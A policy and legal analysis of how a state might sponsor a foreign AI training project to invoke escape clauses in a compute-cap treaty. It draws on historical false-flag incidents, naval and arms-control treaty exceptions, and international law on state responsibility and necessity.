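During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war occurred (Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*). Johnson (2021) writes in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many considered the idea unworkable, but he argues that digital technology has made it more plausible.

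The Modern War Institute article, which Johnson also wrote, describes two invented scenarios for how it might happen now. In one, a state hires hackers to plant a fake video in a second state's intelligence systems. The video shows commanders of a third state planning a surprise attack, and the second state strikes first. In the other, an attacker hits both rivals at once, so that each blames the other. The nearest real event in the article dates from 2016, when a news site falsely reported an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. A tweet commits a country to little, though, and neither military attacked.

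In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that accidents and mischief lead to war only if someone decides to fight. He thought the pressure to decide badly came from the advantage of striking first. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes can't wait to find out who set off an explosion. If its forces can survive an attack, it has time to investigate, and its rival can be calmer too.

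By this reasoning, A and B are better placed than the nuclear powers of 1960. C's run of 5 × 10^24 operations would take about 145 days on the thousand chips in the example. A sponsor with far more chips could shorten that, but B would probably have weeks to ask who was paying. That time helps little if both governments believe even a short lead in AI would be decisive.

Schelling also worried about how two sides on alert would stand down, since the first to relax is exposed until the other follows. A and B would face the same difficulty if they both exceeded the cap because of C. Even if the project in C were closed, they still wouldn't know which of them should stop first.

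### Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila

States have staged attacks and then cited them as grounds for action. In the three best-known cases, all from the 1930s, they did so to excuse the use of force.

On 18 September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden, now Shenyang. The blast did so little damage that a train crossed the spot soon afterwards. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, took the city by the next morning and occupied most of Manchuria within about five months. A League of Nations commission concluded in 1932 that the operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though it allowed that some officers might have believed they were. In 1956 one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, published an account of the plan.

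On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station in Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Much of the detail comes from an affidavit that Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, gave for the Nuremberg trials. The next day, with the invasion of Poland under way, Hitler complained to parliament of border incidents but did not name Gleiwitz. He had told his generals on 22 August that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war, and that it did not matter whether people believed it.

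On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at Mainila, a border village. Finland denied it and proposed a joint inquiry. Its guns were out of range, and its border guards had recorded shots from the Soviet side. Two days later the Soviet government renounced its non-aggression pact with Finland, claiming that Finland had already broken it, and on 30 November Soviet troops invaded. Most historians think the Soviets staged the shelling or made up the casualties, but nobody has published an order to do either.

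In each case the suspected or proven culprits were the accusing state's own soldiers or police, so these were false-flag attacks. None involved a separate Chinese, Polish or Finnish group that took foreign money and pursued its own aims. The incidents also didn't release any state from a cap on weapons. Germany had renounced the Versailles limits four years before Gleiwitz. An old agreement with Russia limited Japan to 15 railway guards per kilometre of line in Manchuria, but Japan justified the occupation as self-defence and did not ask for a higher limit. Mainila comes closest, because Moscow used the incident to declare itself free of a treaty, but that treaty restricted what the Soviet army could do to Finland and did not limit the army's size.

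### The pretexts of 1935 and 1936

Germany escaped a capability limit in 1935 without a proxy. On 16 March, Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed ten. He publicly argued that the other powers had not disarmed as they had promised, that the Soviet Union had a huge army, and that France had just moved to extend military service from one year to two.

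All of this was true or nearly true, but it did not explain the decision. The German army had adopted a plan for 21 divisions in December 1933, and it was already more than twice its legal size before the French acted. France was lengthening service partly because few boys had been born during the First World War and partly because Germany was rearming. By rearming, Germany had helped to produce the threat it cited, and it had done so without secretly paying anyone in France.

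A year later, on 7 March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the western border region that Germany had promised at Versailles, and again at Locarno in 1925, to keep demilitarised. His excuse was that France's new pact of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union had broken the Locarno agreement. France offered to put that question to the international court at The Hague, but Germany did not take up the offer. In February Hitler had discussed the pact with his ambassador in Rome as a suitable occasion for the move.

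Germany used the Franco-Soviet pact and the French conscription law as pretexts, but it had arranged neither. Some threats do justify an exception, as when Israel agreed to let Egypt move extra troops into Sinai to fight militants.

No state in these five cases secretly sponsored a foreign threat and then cited it to justify exceeding a capability limit. At Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila, a state probably or certainly manufactured the threat, and in 1935 Germany cited a threat to justify exceeding a limit.

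### When it would pay

A rough calculation shows what would make a government try both together. Let V be A's gain from the extra capability and R its loss when B builds more in response. Let L be the penalty if B proves A's sponsorship in time to stop the scheme, d the probability of that, and c the cost of the project in C. If B proves it in time, A gains nothing and B does not build. The scheme then pays on average if

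(1 − d)(V − R) − dL − c > 0,

which is the same as

d < (V − R − c) / (V − R + L).

With the invented values V = 10, R = 4, L = 20 and c = 1, the sponsor can expect to gain from the scheme if the chance of timely proof is below about 0.19. If B responds more strongly and R rises to 8, the chance must be below about 0.045. If R exceeds V, the sponsor can't expect to gain even if it is certain of escaping detection. B's ability to match A therefore deters the scheme without help from investigators, but B has to accept an arms race to use it.

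The penalty matters just as much, and L = 20 may be too high. Newspapers and politicians exposed much of Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s, and foreign governments did almost nothing about it. With L at zero and R at 4, the scheme is worthwhile for any d up to about 0.83. Proof here means whatever persuades B to act. That may be less evidence than a court would want, or much more if B prefers good relations.

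The formula assumes that the project in C will alarm B enough for A to get its exception. If there is only an even chance of that, the expected gain halves, and with the first set of numbers the threshold falls from 0.19 to about 0.087. The formula also leaves out the possibility that B might discover the payments only after A has trained its model. A would then keep the capability but face sanctions, or at least a partner that no longer believed its warnings.

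Proxies can also disobey. C's company might sell its model to A's enemies, or continue after A tells it to stop. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of doing harm worth 30 to A, whether or not anyone discovers the sponsorship. That reduces the expected payoff by 3, so the scheme is worthwhile only if d is below about 0.077. If the chance is one in five, the scheme is never worthwhile. Germany faced this problem in 1923, when its secret labour battalions tried to overthrow the government.

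A state also does not always decide as one body. The officers who planned Mukden acted without the approval of their cabinet, which tried to contain the fighting and fell within three months. A faction may go ahead with a scheme that does the country more harm than good, because the faction gets the benefit and most of the harm falls on others.

Finally, A could use an existing threat as its excuse, as Germany did in 1935. It would then have no project to pay for and no sponsorship to hide, so c and d would drop out and the payoff would be V − R. B might find this excuse less convincing and respond more strongly, but even if R rose to 8, A would still gain 2. Sponsoring a more convincing threat, with R at 4, would give A a higher payoff only if the chance of timely proof were below about 0.115. Above that, A would do better to wait for another country to do something alarming.

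## Treaty clauses that let a party exceed a limit when threatened

State A can use alarm about the project in State C only if its agreement with State B contains an escape clause, which lets a party exceed a limit, suspend its obligations or leave the agreement in stated circumstances.

Governments insist on these clauses because nobody can predict what non-parties will build over the next ten years. A narrow exception can also protect the rest of a treaty, because a navy that needs more destroyers can keep them and still honour its limits on battleships.

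How easily a party can abuse such a clause depends on who judges the threat, how soon the party may exceed the limit and by how much, and whether the limit later applies again.

### Old destroyers and the treaty of 1930

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy, rivals in the Mediterranean, stayed outside these caps. According to the New Zealand Herald editorial *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936), the other three added an escalator clause as an afterthought, mainly because that rivalry was almost certain to affect British security.

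Article 21 in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* let a party exceed its limits when its security needs were "in the opinion of that Party materially affected by new construction" of a power outside the caps. The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and could then go ahead at once. The others could make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship. Article 21 set no maximum, and it did not exclude foreign warships that the complaining party had itself financed or built. A party could therefore have helped a non-party to build submarines and then cited them to justify exceeding its own limits, though there is no evidence that any did.

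Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers beyond its 150,000-ton cap. Its case was plausible. The Herald, a sympathetic newspaper, counted more than 70 submarines that non-parties in Europe had begun or planned, and only 27 new British destroyers to replace 117 old ones.

The United States then announced, "very reluctantly", that it would also keep 40,000 extra tons, the Horowhenua Chronicle's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS* (1936) reported. Japan's destroyer cap was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share of the extra tonnage was about 28,000 tons. It did not have enough old destroyers to fill that share, so it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. But Britain had invoked the clause only for destroyers. Bingham's *500.A15A3/1817* reported that a British official told the US ambassador the old submarines were not very alarming in practice.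 Washington cared more about the procedure. It accepted that Japan was "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that Japan invoked Article 21 itself, as Turner and Dooman recorded in *500.A15A3/1857*.

Japan agreed to do so, citing the needs of national defence "in the present international situation" but naming no foreign ships. Britain was similarly vague in December, when it decided to use Article 21 again to keep five old cruisers. The navy minister cited the "deterioration of the general international situation", according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4* (1936). By then the parties had largely stopped asking whether new construction by a non-party had triggered the clause. They had little reason to argue, since the ships were old and the caps were due to expire at the end of the month.

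### Japan's silence and the treaty of 1936

Japan wanted the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. It left the next naval conference a few weeks after it began because the others would not negotiate on that basis, according to Senate testimony by the chief US delegate, Norman Davis, on ibiblio. Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty without Japan in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each ship but not total tonnage.

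NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two ways to raise the limits on battleships. The first was automatic and did not require any party to claim or prove a threat. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

Because one country's refusal was enough to raise the limit, a party that secretly wanted bigger guns could have encouraged another to refuse, but the diplomatic record suggests otherwise. Britain planned to warn Japan that it might be the only power opposing the limit, according to the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*. Japan still refused on 27 March 1937, as Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937) records, and the limit rose. This was awkward for Britain, which had already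 begun battleships with 14-inch guns, while the United States had not yet laid down its new battleships and gave them 16-inch guns.

The second way, Article 25, looked stricter than the 1930 clause. It applied only if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits. A party that wanted to respond had to state exactly what it proposed and why, then consult the others about keeping the increase as small as possible. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, after 90 days all of them could exceed the limits until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, and each still judged for itself how large an increase it needed.

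By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the limit at the time. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they would resume their "liberty of action" unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938). Japan refused a week later, arguing that its silence did not logically imply that it was building such ships, as reported in *DETAILS REFUSED* in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

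In a telegram to London, *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, US secretary of state Cordell Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship that would trigger Article 25. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, but on its face that article freed a party only from its declared building programme for the current year. In mid-March, in *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, he accepted Article 25. To get round the lack of proof, he suggested saying that Japan's refusal to give information left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

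Britain used almost the same argument when it and the United States gave notice at the end of March, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit. *The Times*, quoted in Papers Past's *NAVAL EXPANSION*, saw a "bare possibility" that the three-month wait would make the increase unnecessary. During the wait, Britain asked Japan for an assurance but did not get one.

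The consultation restrained the increase somewhat. Hull had wanted no upper limit on size or guns, but on 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938), the new tonnage limit was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest all three could accept. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The old limit never returned, because war broke out the next year.

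The reports about Japan were correct, though their figures were if anything too low. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Naval circles in Tokyo nevertheless said in April 1938 that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the other powers did, which made the Western response a pretext for ships already under construction.

The three governments reached the right conclusion from evidence that one of them privately considered inadequate. An honest party needs some freedom to act on such evidence, but a sponsor can exploit that freedom. Japan said it needed secrecy because its navy was weaker, and an AI company in C would have commercial reasons to keep its training runs secret. If silence is enough to confirm a rumour, A only has to start the rumour and ask the company to say nothing.

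### Extra Egyptian forces in Sinai

Egypt can exceed its force limits in Sinai only with Israel's consent. Israel returned the peninsula under their 1979 peace treaty, and both countries accepted limits on their forces near the border.

| Zone | Location | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the Suez Canal | 22,000 Egyptian troops, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 480 armoured personnel vehicles |
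| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, beside Israel and Gaza | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and international peacekeepers |
| D | A strip inside Israel | 4,000 Israeli troops and 180 armoured personnel vehicles, with no tanks or artillery |

The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), a body outside the United Nations, monitors the zones. The treaty lets the two governments change these arrangements by mutual agreement. In practice, Egypt asks to send particular units and weapons, Israel agrees or refuses, and the MFO monitors what they agreed. In 2005, for example, Israel approved 750 Egyptian border guards for the frontier with Gaza as its own troops were leaving.

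Militant attacks after Egypt's revolution of 2011 led to much larger increases in Egypt's forces in Sinai. In August 2011 gunmen who crossed from Sinai killed eight Israelis near Eilat. A year later militants killed 16 Egyptian soldiers near Rafah, stole an armoured vehicle and broke through the border into Israel. Egypt sent tanks into northern Sinai, then withdrew some after Israel complained that it had not approved all of them. The main militant group joined Islamic State in 2014. Israel later approved tanks, helicopters and aircraft in areas where the treaty allowed only light forces, and by 2018 Egypt had dozens of battalions there.

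There is no good public evidence that Egypt sponsored these attacks. Militants killed more than 3,000 soldiers and police by the government's count, and an attack on a mosque in 2017 killed more than 300 worshippers. A government could in theory encourage such a group, or leave it alone, to get more troops near a border, but it would have to convince its neighbour that the troops were there to fight the militants. Israel had its own intelligence on Sinai and had reason to want the militants defeated, because they also attacked Israelis. State B would have no comparable reason to help A if C's model appeared to endanger only A.

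The consent requirement was less effective at getting the extra forces withdrawn. Egypt had largely defeated the insurgency by 2023, but many of those forces stayed. After the war in Gaza began that October, Egypt feared that fighting or Israeli policy would drive large numbers of Palestinians into Sinai, and it reinforced the area again.

In early 2025 Israel's ambassador in Washington accused Egypt of building bases suited only to offensive operations. That September Israeli and US officials told reporters that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had asked the Trump administration to press Egypt to reduce its forces. Israeli officials pointed to longer runways and to underground storage sites that could hold missiles, though they had no evidence that the sites did. Egypt replied that it needed the deployments to secure its border and had coordinated them with the other parties to the treaty.

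The two countries kept cooperating, and in December Israel approved a gas deal with Egypt worth about $35 billion. But according to Israeli press reports, Netanyahu told a closed session of a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that Egypt's growing strength needed watching. Outsiders can't judge the dispute properly, because the MFO's inspection reports and most of Israel's approvals are confidential. Some of the forces Israel objected to in 2025 may be ones it had approved years earlier for a different purpose.

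### Russia's flank limits and the war in Chechnya

The CFE treaty, which capped tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe, set lower limits for the northern and southern flanks. NATO members on the flanks, such as Norway and Turkey, did not want the Soviet Union to move its weapons from central Europe to their borders. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia was limited to 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces across two flank military districts, one around St Petersburg and the other in the North Caucasus, which includes Chechnya. The treaty allowed small temporary deployments but had no escalator clause. A state that needed much more had to either persuade all 30 parties to amend the limits or withdraw from the treaty with 150 days' notice.

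President Boris Yeltsin asked for relief from the treaty's limits in September 1993, more than a year before Russia invaded Chechnya. The request had some merit, since the North Caucasus had become a troubled frontier after the Soviet Union broke up. The invasion in December 1994 gave Russia a stronger argument for relief, and Russia was well over the limits when they took full effect in November 1995.

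In May 1996 the parties revised the limits by removing several regions from the flank zone and giving Russia three years to meet the original numbers in the smaller area. Across the old, larger area, Russia could keep 1,800 tanks and 3,700 armoured combat vehicles from 1999, and more until then. This almost tripled its allowance of armoured combat vehicles there. The first Chechen war ended about three months after the deal, but the revised limits stayed. Russia exceeded even these when it went to war in Chechnya again in 1999. The parties then signed a new version of the treaty with a higher limit on armoured combat vehicles in the flank zone, but it never came into force.

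Russia had also used a proxy in Chechnya. On 26 November 1994 Chechen opponents of the separatist government attacked Grozny, the capital. Russia's counter-intelligence service had secretly armed them and recruited Russian soldiers to crew their tanks. The attack failed, and the separatists captured some of the crews. Russia's defence minister denied that these men were connected to the army. Russia invaded about two weeks later.

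This comes close to proxy provocation, since Russia secretly sponsored an armed group, helped turn a standoff into a war, and then used the war to justify exceeding a limit. But Russia seems to have wanted its allies to take Grozny so that it would not have to invade. The threat it later cited came from the separatists those allies were fighting. Nothing suggests that Russia staged the attack to get a better deal on its flank limits, which were minor compared with the war.

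The other parties accepted the new limits partly to keep Russia in the treaty. The requirement that all 30 agree gave them less control than it seems to, because Russia had already exceeded the old limits and they had no attractive way to make it comply.

### Withdrawal for supreme interests

Many arms treaties let a party leave altogether if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give notice and describe the events, but no court or committee has to approve its decision. A government can therefore use such a clause without manufacturing a threat, although using a proxy to create one would make its explanation more convincing.

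The United States used a clause like this to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which since 1972 had tightly restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, citing states and groups outside the treaty that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles. The danger was real, since North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998 and al-Qaeda had attacked New York and Washington three months before the notice. But President George W. Bush had promised a national missile defence in his 2000 election campaign, so the September 2001 attacks cannot have been his original reason for wanting to leave. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. When it took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no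 longer bound by START II, a separate agreement to cut nuclear weapons.

North Korea gave much less convincing reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. In March 1993 it cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise and international inspectors' demands to visit two sites. The inspectors had already found inconsistencies in its declarations about plutonium. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

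In January 2003 North Korea revived its notice of withdrawal, again blamed the United States and the inspectors, and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Both times its government was hiding facts that bore on its claim, but it managed without a proxy.

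In 2025 five European states used a different withdrawal rule to leave the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five cited a threat that was plainly real and that Russia had created. Russia had never joined the convention and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

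The convention requires a state to give six months' notice of withdrawal and an explanation. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The naval treaty of 1936, by contrast, let a party at war suspend its obligations as soon as it notified the others.

Under the landmine rule, starting a war as a pretext for leaving is useless, because the war would keep the government bound. The rule also bound Ukraine while it was fighting an invader that could lay mines freely. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, and several other parties objected that the convention does not allow this. The rule gives an honest government a reason to leave before it is certain that it needs to. An aggressor could also exploit the rule by attacking during the notice period to keep its victim bound.

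### What a safeguard costs an honest party

| Clause | Who judges the threat | How soon a party may act | How far it may go | Does the limit return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1930 | The party itself | At once | As far as it says it needs | The caps expired within months |
| Naval treaty, 1936: guns | Nobody | On a fixed date | From 14 to 16 inches | No |
| Naval treaty, 1936: Article 25 | The party itself, if a non-party exceeds the limits | After 90 days | As far as it thinks necessary, after consultation | No |
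| Sinai | Egypt and Israel together | When both agree | As far as both agree | In principle, but many forces stayed |
| CFE flank revision | All 30 parties | After all agree, though Russia did not wait | To the new limits | No |
| ABM Treaty | The party itself | After six months | It leaves altogether | No |
| NPT | The party itself | After three months | It leaves altogether | No |
| Landmine ban | The party itself | After six months, or when any armed conflict ends | It leaves altogether | No |

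None of these clauses depends on whether the party invoking it helped cause the threat. The closest general rule, in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, bars a party from invoking a change of circumstances only if the change results from that party's own breach. Most of these texts therefore do little to stop a sponsor that hides its payments, except where it needs another state's agreement.

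Requiring B's consent is the strongest obstacle to using a manufactured threat, because A has to convince B before it builds. B can ask who paid for the project in C and refuse until it gets an answer. But an honest A then depends on a rival that may want it to fall behind or may demand an unrelated concession. Israel often agreed because it feared the same militants. B might even be secretly sponsoring C, in which case it would be judging a threat it helped create.

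A waiting period gives B time to investigate, which makes timely proof more likely, but the delay does more harm when the weapon can be built quickly. Ninety days mattered little to a navy that needed several years to finish a battleship. In the running example, C's training run takes 145 days. If A discovers it on day 60 and gives notice the same day, a 90-day wait prevents A from starting until day 150, after C has finished. An honest A would probably start early in secret, and then it would be cheating too. Finke cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which about 28 per cent had notice periods shorter than four months, so the NPT's three months is fairly quick.

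If A's use of the exception also lets B build more, as under the 1930 London Naval Treaty, A gains less by using it fraudulently. But even an honest response to a threat from C can then start an arms race. In 1936, British worries about submarines in the Mediterranean led to Japan keeping more submarines in the Pacific.

Requiring a specific event helps only if the parties also require proof of it. The naval powers wrote a factual trigger in 1936 but accepted rumour and silence as proof two years later. They made another rule, Article 26, harder to abuse by barring a party from citing another party's lawful building as a change of circumstances. If a treaty similarly barred a party from citing threats it had financed, A's payments would at least be relevant, although B would still have to find them. This would place little burden on an honest government, apart from the disclosures it might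 have to make about its investments abroad.

A treaty can reduce what a sponsor gains by capping how far a party may exceed the limit and setting a date when the exception ends. These terms work better for troops and tanks than for AI. Egypt can withdraw a battalion when the danger has passed, but A can keep a trained model, or a copy of it, after its permission to train has expired. The exception could also end too soon for an honest A, which would have to ask again if C's project continued past the end date.

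Strict conditions on exceptions also push governments towards withdrawal. A party that cannot get an exception may leave the treaty, as five states left the landmine ban, and it then escapes all its other obligations under the treaty. A dishonest A usually gains less from withdrawal than from an exception, because withdrawal immediately frees B to build too. Withdrawal becomes attractive if A has used the notice period, or the months before it, to prepare.

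## When international law holds the sponsor responsible

Suppose State B discovers that State A paid for the project in State C. A can still defend its own large training run with four claims:

1. The threat from C is real.
2. The company in C does not act for A, so its conduct is not A's.
3. The law permits A to respond.
4. A's response is necessary and proportionate.

B may never be able to disprove the second claim, because a state can pay for most of a foreign project without becoming legally responsible for what the project does. B has a better chance with the third, since some rules stop a state from relying on a danger it helped to create. But those rules have gaps, and A can choose an excuse they don't cover.

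The first claim is at least partly true in the example, since the company has trained a model with five times the permitted compute. But a state that pleads necessity before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, has to prove a "grave and imminent peril", and a large project is not always one. The best evidence of what C's model can do might be A's secret copy of it, which A could hardly present in court.

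### Whose act the training run was

A state breaks international law when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote articles setting out whose conduct counts as a state's. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

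The payments are the easiest conduct to attribute to A. A's intelligence service is part of the state, and under Article 7 its official acts count as A's even if it exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. A therefore can't escape responsibility for the payments by showing that its president didn't know about them.

Holding a state responsible for the company's actions is harder, because private conduct does not normally count as a state's. Article 8 makes an exception when a private group acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Judges have disagreed about how much control is enough.

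In the 1980s the United States funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua asked the ICJ to hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, including killings and kidnappings. The court ruled in 1986 that even heavy dependence on American support did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and it had not. The court did hold the United States responsible for the acts of its own personnel and the operatives they directed, such as mining Nicaraguan harbours.

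A UN criminal tribunal used a looser test in 1999. It was trying Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes against Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some charges applied only if the war was between states, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The trial judges had followed *Nicaragua* and acquitted him on those charges. The appeal judges convicted him, holding that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. Money and equipment alone did not amount to overall control, but Yugoslavia had also taken part in planning and supervising the army's operations.

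In 2007, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had supplied those forces and paid some of their officers, but the court found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or had effective control of it. The court said the overall control test stretched the connection between a state and a proxy too far, although it might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international. It still ruled that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to stop them.

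Applied to C's company, the two tests would probably give these answers to the question of whether the training run was A's act:

| What B can prove about A | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| It bought shares in the company | No | No |
| It paid for the whole project but left decisions to the company | No | No |
| It also helped plan and supervise the company's work | Only if it directed this training run | Probably |
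| It ordered the training run | Yes | Yes |

The last column is less certain, because the *Tadić* judges were considering an army and might have treated a company differently. In a case between states, B should expect the ICJ to apply its own test.

B could also rely on A's hidden ownership of the company. Tribunals have attributed a company's acts to a state that used its ownership to achieve a particular result, though ownership alone is not enough. They can also disregard a company's separate identity when it is merely a device for fraud or evasion. A message from A's fund telling the managers to exceed 10^24 operations would be much better evidence than a share register. If A had told them to stay below the cap and they ignored it, A would probably not be responsible unless it controlled the run itself.

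Even if B wins on this point, it may still lose the case. The invented agreement binds everyone under A's and B's jurisdiction, and A would argue that a company in C is outside their jurisdiction. B would answer that a government remains bound by its own promise wherever it acts.

Two other articles add little here. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. Approval alone is not enough. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the state. A provocateur would condemn C's project rather than adopt it, and a sponsor that quietly used a copy of the model would probably not be acknowledging the project clearly enough for Article 11 to apply.

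Article 16 covers a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. The helper must intend to assist the breach, and the act must also be unlawful for the helper to commit. But C never joined the agreement, so its government does nothing wrong by allowing the project, and A has no wrongful act to assist. If C were a party, Article 16 could apply, but B might have trouble getting a judgment, because the ICJ will not rule on A's conduct if that requires first ruling on C's conduct without C's consent.

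B would also have to prove all this from records that A holds. In 1949 the ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence against Albania, which controlled the waters where mines had damaged British warships. But in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court did not order Serbia to produce uncensored minutes of its defence council. Proof can also come late. German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916. An arbitral commission rejected the American claims in 1930 and found Germany responsible only in 1939, after evidence emerged of fraud in the German defence.

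### When the payments are themselves unlawful

B can also complain about the payments themselves, since they are A's own act. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that funding the contras was by itself an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs, and that arming and training them was also an unlawful use of force. The United States therefore owed Nicaragua reparation for its support, even though most of what the contras did was not legally attributable to the United States.

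The court set a higher threshold for an armed attack, the kind of act that entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. Konchak notes in *Cold War and Peace* (2021) that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed groups into another country to carry out operations as serious as an army's, but not by giving rebels weapons or logistical support. Konchak argues that this law does not deal adequately with modern proxy warfare, and that victims of indirect aggression need a more effective right to defend themselves. A wider right would still not fit A's payments to an AI company well, because those payments don't arm anyone.

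Those payments may not even be an unlawful intervention. Intervention involves coercion, and the contras were using force against Nicaragua's government, whereas C's government may welcome a new data centre. If A coerced C, for example by threatening its ministers, the main victim would be C, so B would still need to identify an obligation that A owes to B.

If the agreement has no non-circumvention clause, B's best argument is that states must perform treaties in good faith. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ also found that American attacks and a trade embargo undermined the purpose of a 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua. B could similarly argue that A defeats the purpose of a compute cap by paying someone else to exceed it. But some judges disagreed with that part of the ruling, and a court might hesitate to read a ban on foreign investment into an agreement about training.

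### Relying on a danger one helped to create

A's third claim is that the law permits it to respond. To support this claim, A can rely only on the agreement's own exceptions and on general rules that sometimes excuse a state from a treaty. It cannot justify its response as a countermeasure, because a state may take countermeasures only against a state that has wronged it, and B has done nothing wrong and C has broken no promise. Nor can A claim self-defense, because training a model is not an armed attack.

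Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks one likely case is a non-signatory having a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. But the parties in the example did foresee this, since they wrote an exception for it. A court would probably tell A to use that exception.

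If A gets past this, Article 62(2)(b) bars it from citing a change that results from its own breach of the agreement, or of any other international obligation it owes to another party. Article 61(2) contains the same bar for a party that claims the treaty has become impossible to perform. Neither provision covers a party that caused the problem lawfully, so if nothing forbids A from secretly funding a project in a non-party, these provisions do not stop it from citing the project. If the agreement forbids such help, the payments are a breach, and A cannot cite the project if B can show that the payments caused the change.

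Necessity is harder for a sponsor to plead. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of other states. It may not plead necessity if it "contributed to the situation", even lawfully.

The ICJ applied this rule to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build them at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped most of its work, saying the project endangered drinking water and wildlife, and in 1992 it announced that it was ending the treaty. The court ruled in 1997 that the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. Even a real emergency would not have excused Hungary, because it had "helped, by act or omission to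 bring it about". Hungary had asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989. It stopped about three months after the second request.

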